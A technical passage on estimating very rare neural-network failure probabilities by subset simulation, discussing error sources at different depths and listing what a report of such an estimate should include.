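The smallest estimate that has been checked comes from the easiest problem, a smooth score in which only one direction matters. For a trained network, the best check against a precise reference only reaches probabilities near 10⁻⁶·⁵. Nobody has checked an estimate near 10⁻¹⁰⁰, and plain Monte Carlo could never do so because it would need too many samples.

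Testers can also check their programs for mistakes by running them on engineering benchmarks. *Bayesian subset simulation* includes problems with failure probabilities of 5.6 × 10⁻⁹ and 1.5 × 10⁻⁸, each known to within about 0.04%. Plain Monte Carlo would need about 10¹⁵ draws to estimate the smaller one that precisely.

The next-token references cover very small probabilities but become noisy there. A token with probability 10⁻⁹ comes up about four times in 2³² texts, so the error is 48%. At 10⁻⁸ there are about 43 hits and the error is 15%, and at 10⁻⁷ it is 4.8%. Selecting tokens by their measured probability also biases the references upward at the bottom of the range. The benchmark includes a token only if its measured probability is at least 10⁻⁹, which takes five hits. A token with a true probability of 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ gets five or more hits about 7% of the time, and then its reference is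 more than twice its true probability, so a perfect estimator would seem to underestimate it.

When Parulekar and Liu removed tokens with fewer than 20 or 50 hits, their splitting method no longer clearly outperformed the main alternative, QLD, at the symmetric setting. But noise in the reference values can't explain the large errors, because it shifts a result by about 0.2 orders of magnitude at worst.

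### Which errors dominate at which depth

Sampling error grows slowly as failures become rarer, but the other errors grow much faster. The table compares the ideal sampling error with the errors caused by two small mistakes. In the first, imperfect moves put the measured share at every level off by 5% in the same direction. In the second, the real noise is 5% stronger than the tester assumed. The table assumes 10,000 particles, p₀ = 0.1 and a score that is a weighted sum of normal inputs.

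| Failure probability | Sampling noise | Each share off by 5% | Noise 5% stronger than assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 5% | Wrong by a factor of 1.2 | 1.6 times more failures |
| 10⁻⁶ | 7% | 1.3 | 3 times |
| 10⁻¹² | 10% | 1.8 | 10 times |
| 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 31% | 130 | Over a billion times |

The table leaves out missed regions because they can cause an error of any size. A run with 10,000 particles, 1,000 moves per level and 109 levels makes about 10⁹ moves. Even if every move were an independent draw from the input distribution, by the rule of 3 the run could easily miss a region that the score doesn't point to if its probability is below roughly 3 × 10⁻⁹. Real moves overlap, and the later ones stay in a tiny part of the input space, so the run can miss much larger regions too. A result of "below 10⁻¹⁰⁹" therefore depends almost entirely on the assumption that the score leads to every failure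 region.

An error in the input distribution can also make the true failure probability much larger than the estimate, however accurate the sampler is. Suppose a camera has a one-in-a-million chance of developing a fault, and the network fails 1% of the time when it does. The overall failure probability is then at least 10⁻⁸, even if the estimate for a working camera is 10⁻¹⁰⁰.

Wang and colleagues' jailbreak estimates depend on an assumed share of attackers among users, for example 0.1%. They multiplied this share by the attack success rate, which was 5% to 25% in their data, so an attacker share ten times higher would raise the estimate tenfold. They also used a correction factor fitted to one type of attack, and when they applied it to another type, the error was about 42%. Refitting it on labelled examples of the new attack reduced the error to 2.9%.

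For probabilities down to about 10⁻⁴, sampling noise is usually the main concern, and plain Monte Carlo is often good enough. Between about 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹, poor mixing and missed failure regions matter more, but a large plain Monte Carlo run can still reveal them if the network is small. Below about 10⁻⁹, missed failure regions and the wrong input distribution are the main sources of error, and there is usually no reference estimate that would reveal either. An estimate of 10⁻¹⁵ therefore mainly reflects the chosen score and input distribution.

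### What to report with an estimate

No single check catches every error, so a report of a very small failure probability should include all of these:

1. The input distribution, with its source, and the estimate under at least one plausible alternative, such as slightly stronger noise.
2. Every run, including the odd ones, with the mean and the median. Ten runs on the example with x₂ have about a 72% chance of including at least one estimate more than four times higher than the typical one. A mean far above the median is a warning that a few runs found something the others missed.
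3. The ancestry of the failing particles and the number of distinct particles at each level. If all the failures descend from one early particle, as in the runs that ended near 10⁻³, the estimate is little better than a guess. Healthy ancestry doesn't rule out a missed region.
4. Estimates from several scores that differ in kind, since rescaling a score changes nothing. If they disagree by more than their spread, the lower one has probably missed a region.
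5. A plain Monte Carlo check at milder thresholds, where at least a hundred draws pass, and a count of actual failures in the same draws. In the example with x₂, 100,000 plain draws contain at least one failure 96% of the time. If the estimate of 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ were right, they would do so only 3% of the time.
6. An interval computed on the logarithm of the estimate, because the estimates are skewed, with a note that it covers sampling noise only. The upper bound from the plain draws belongs beside it, even if it is thousands of times higher.
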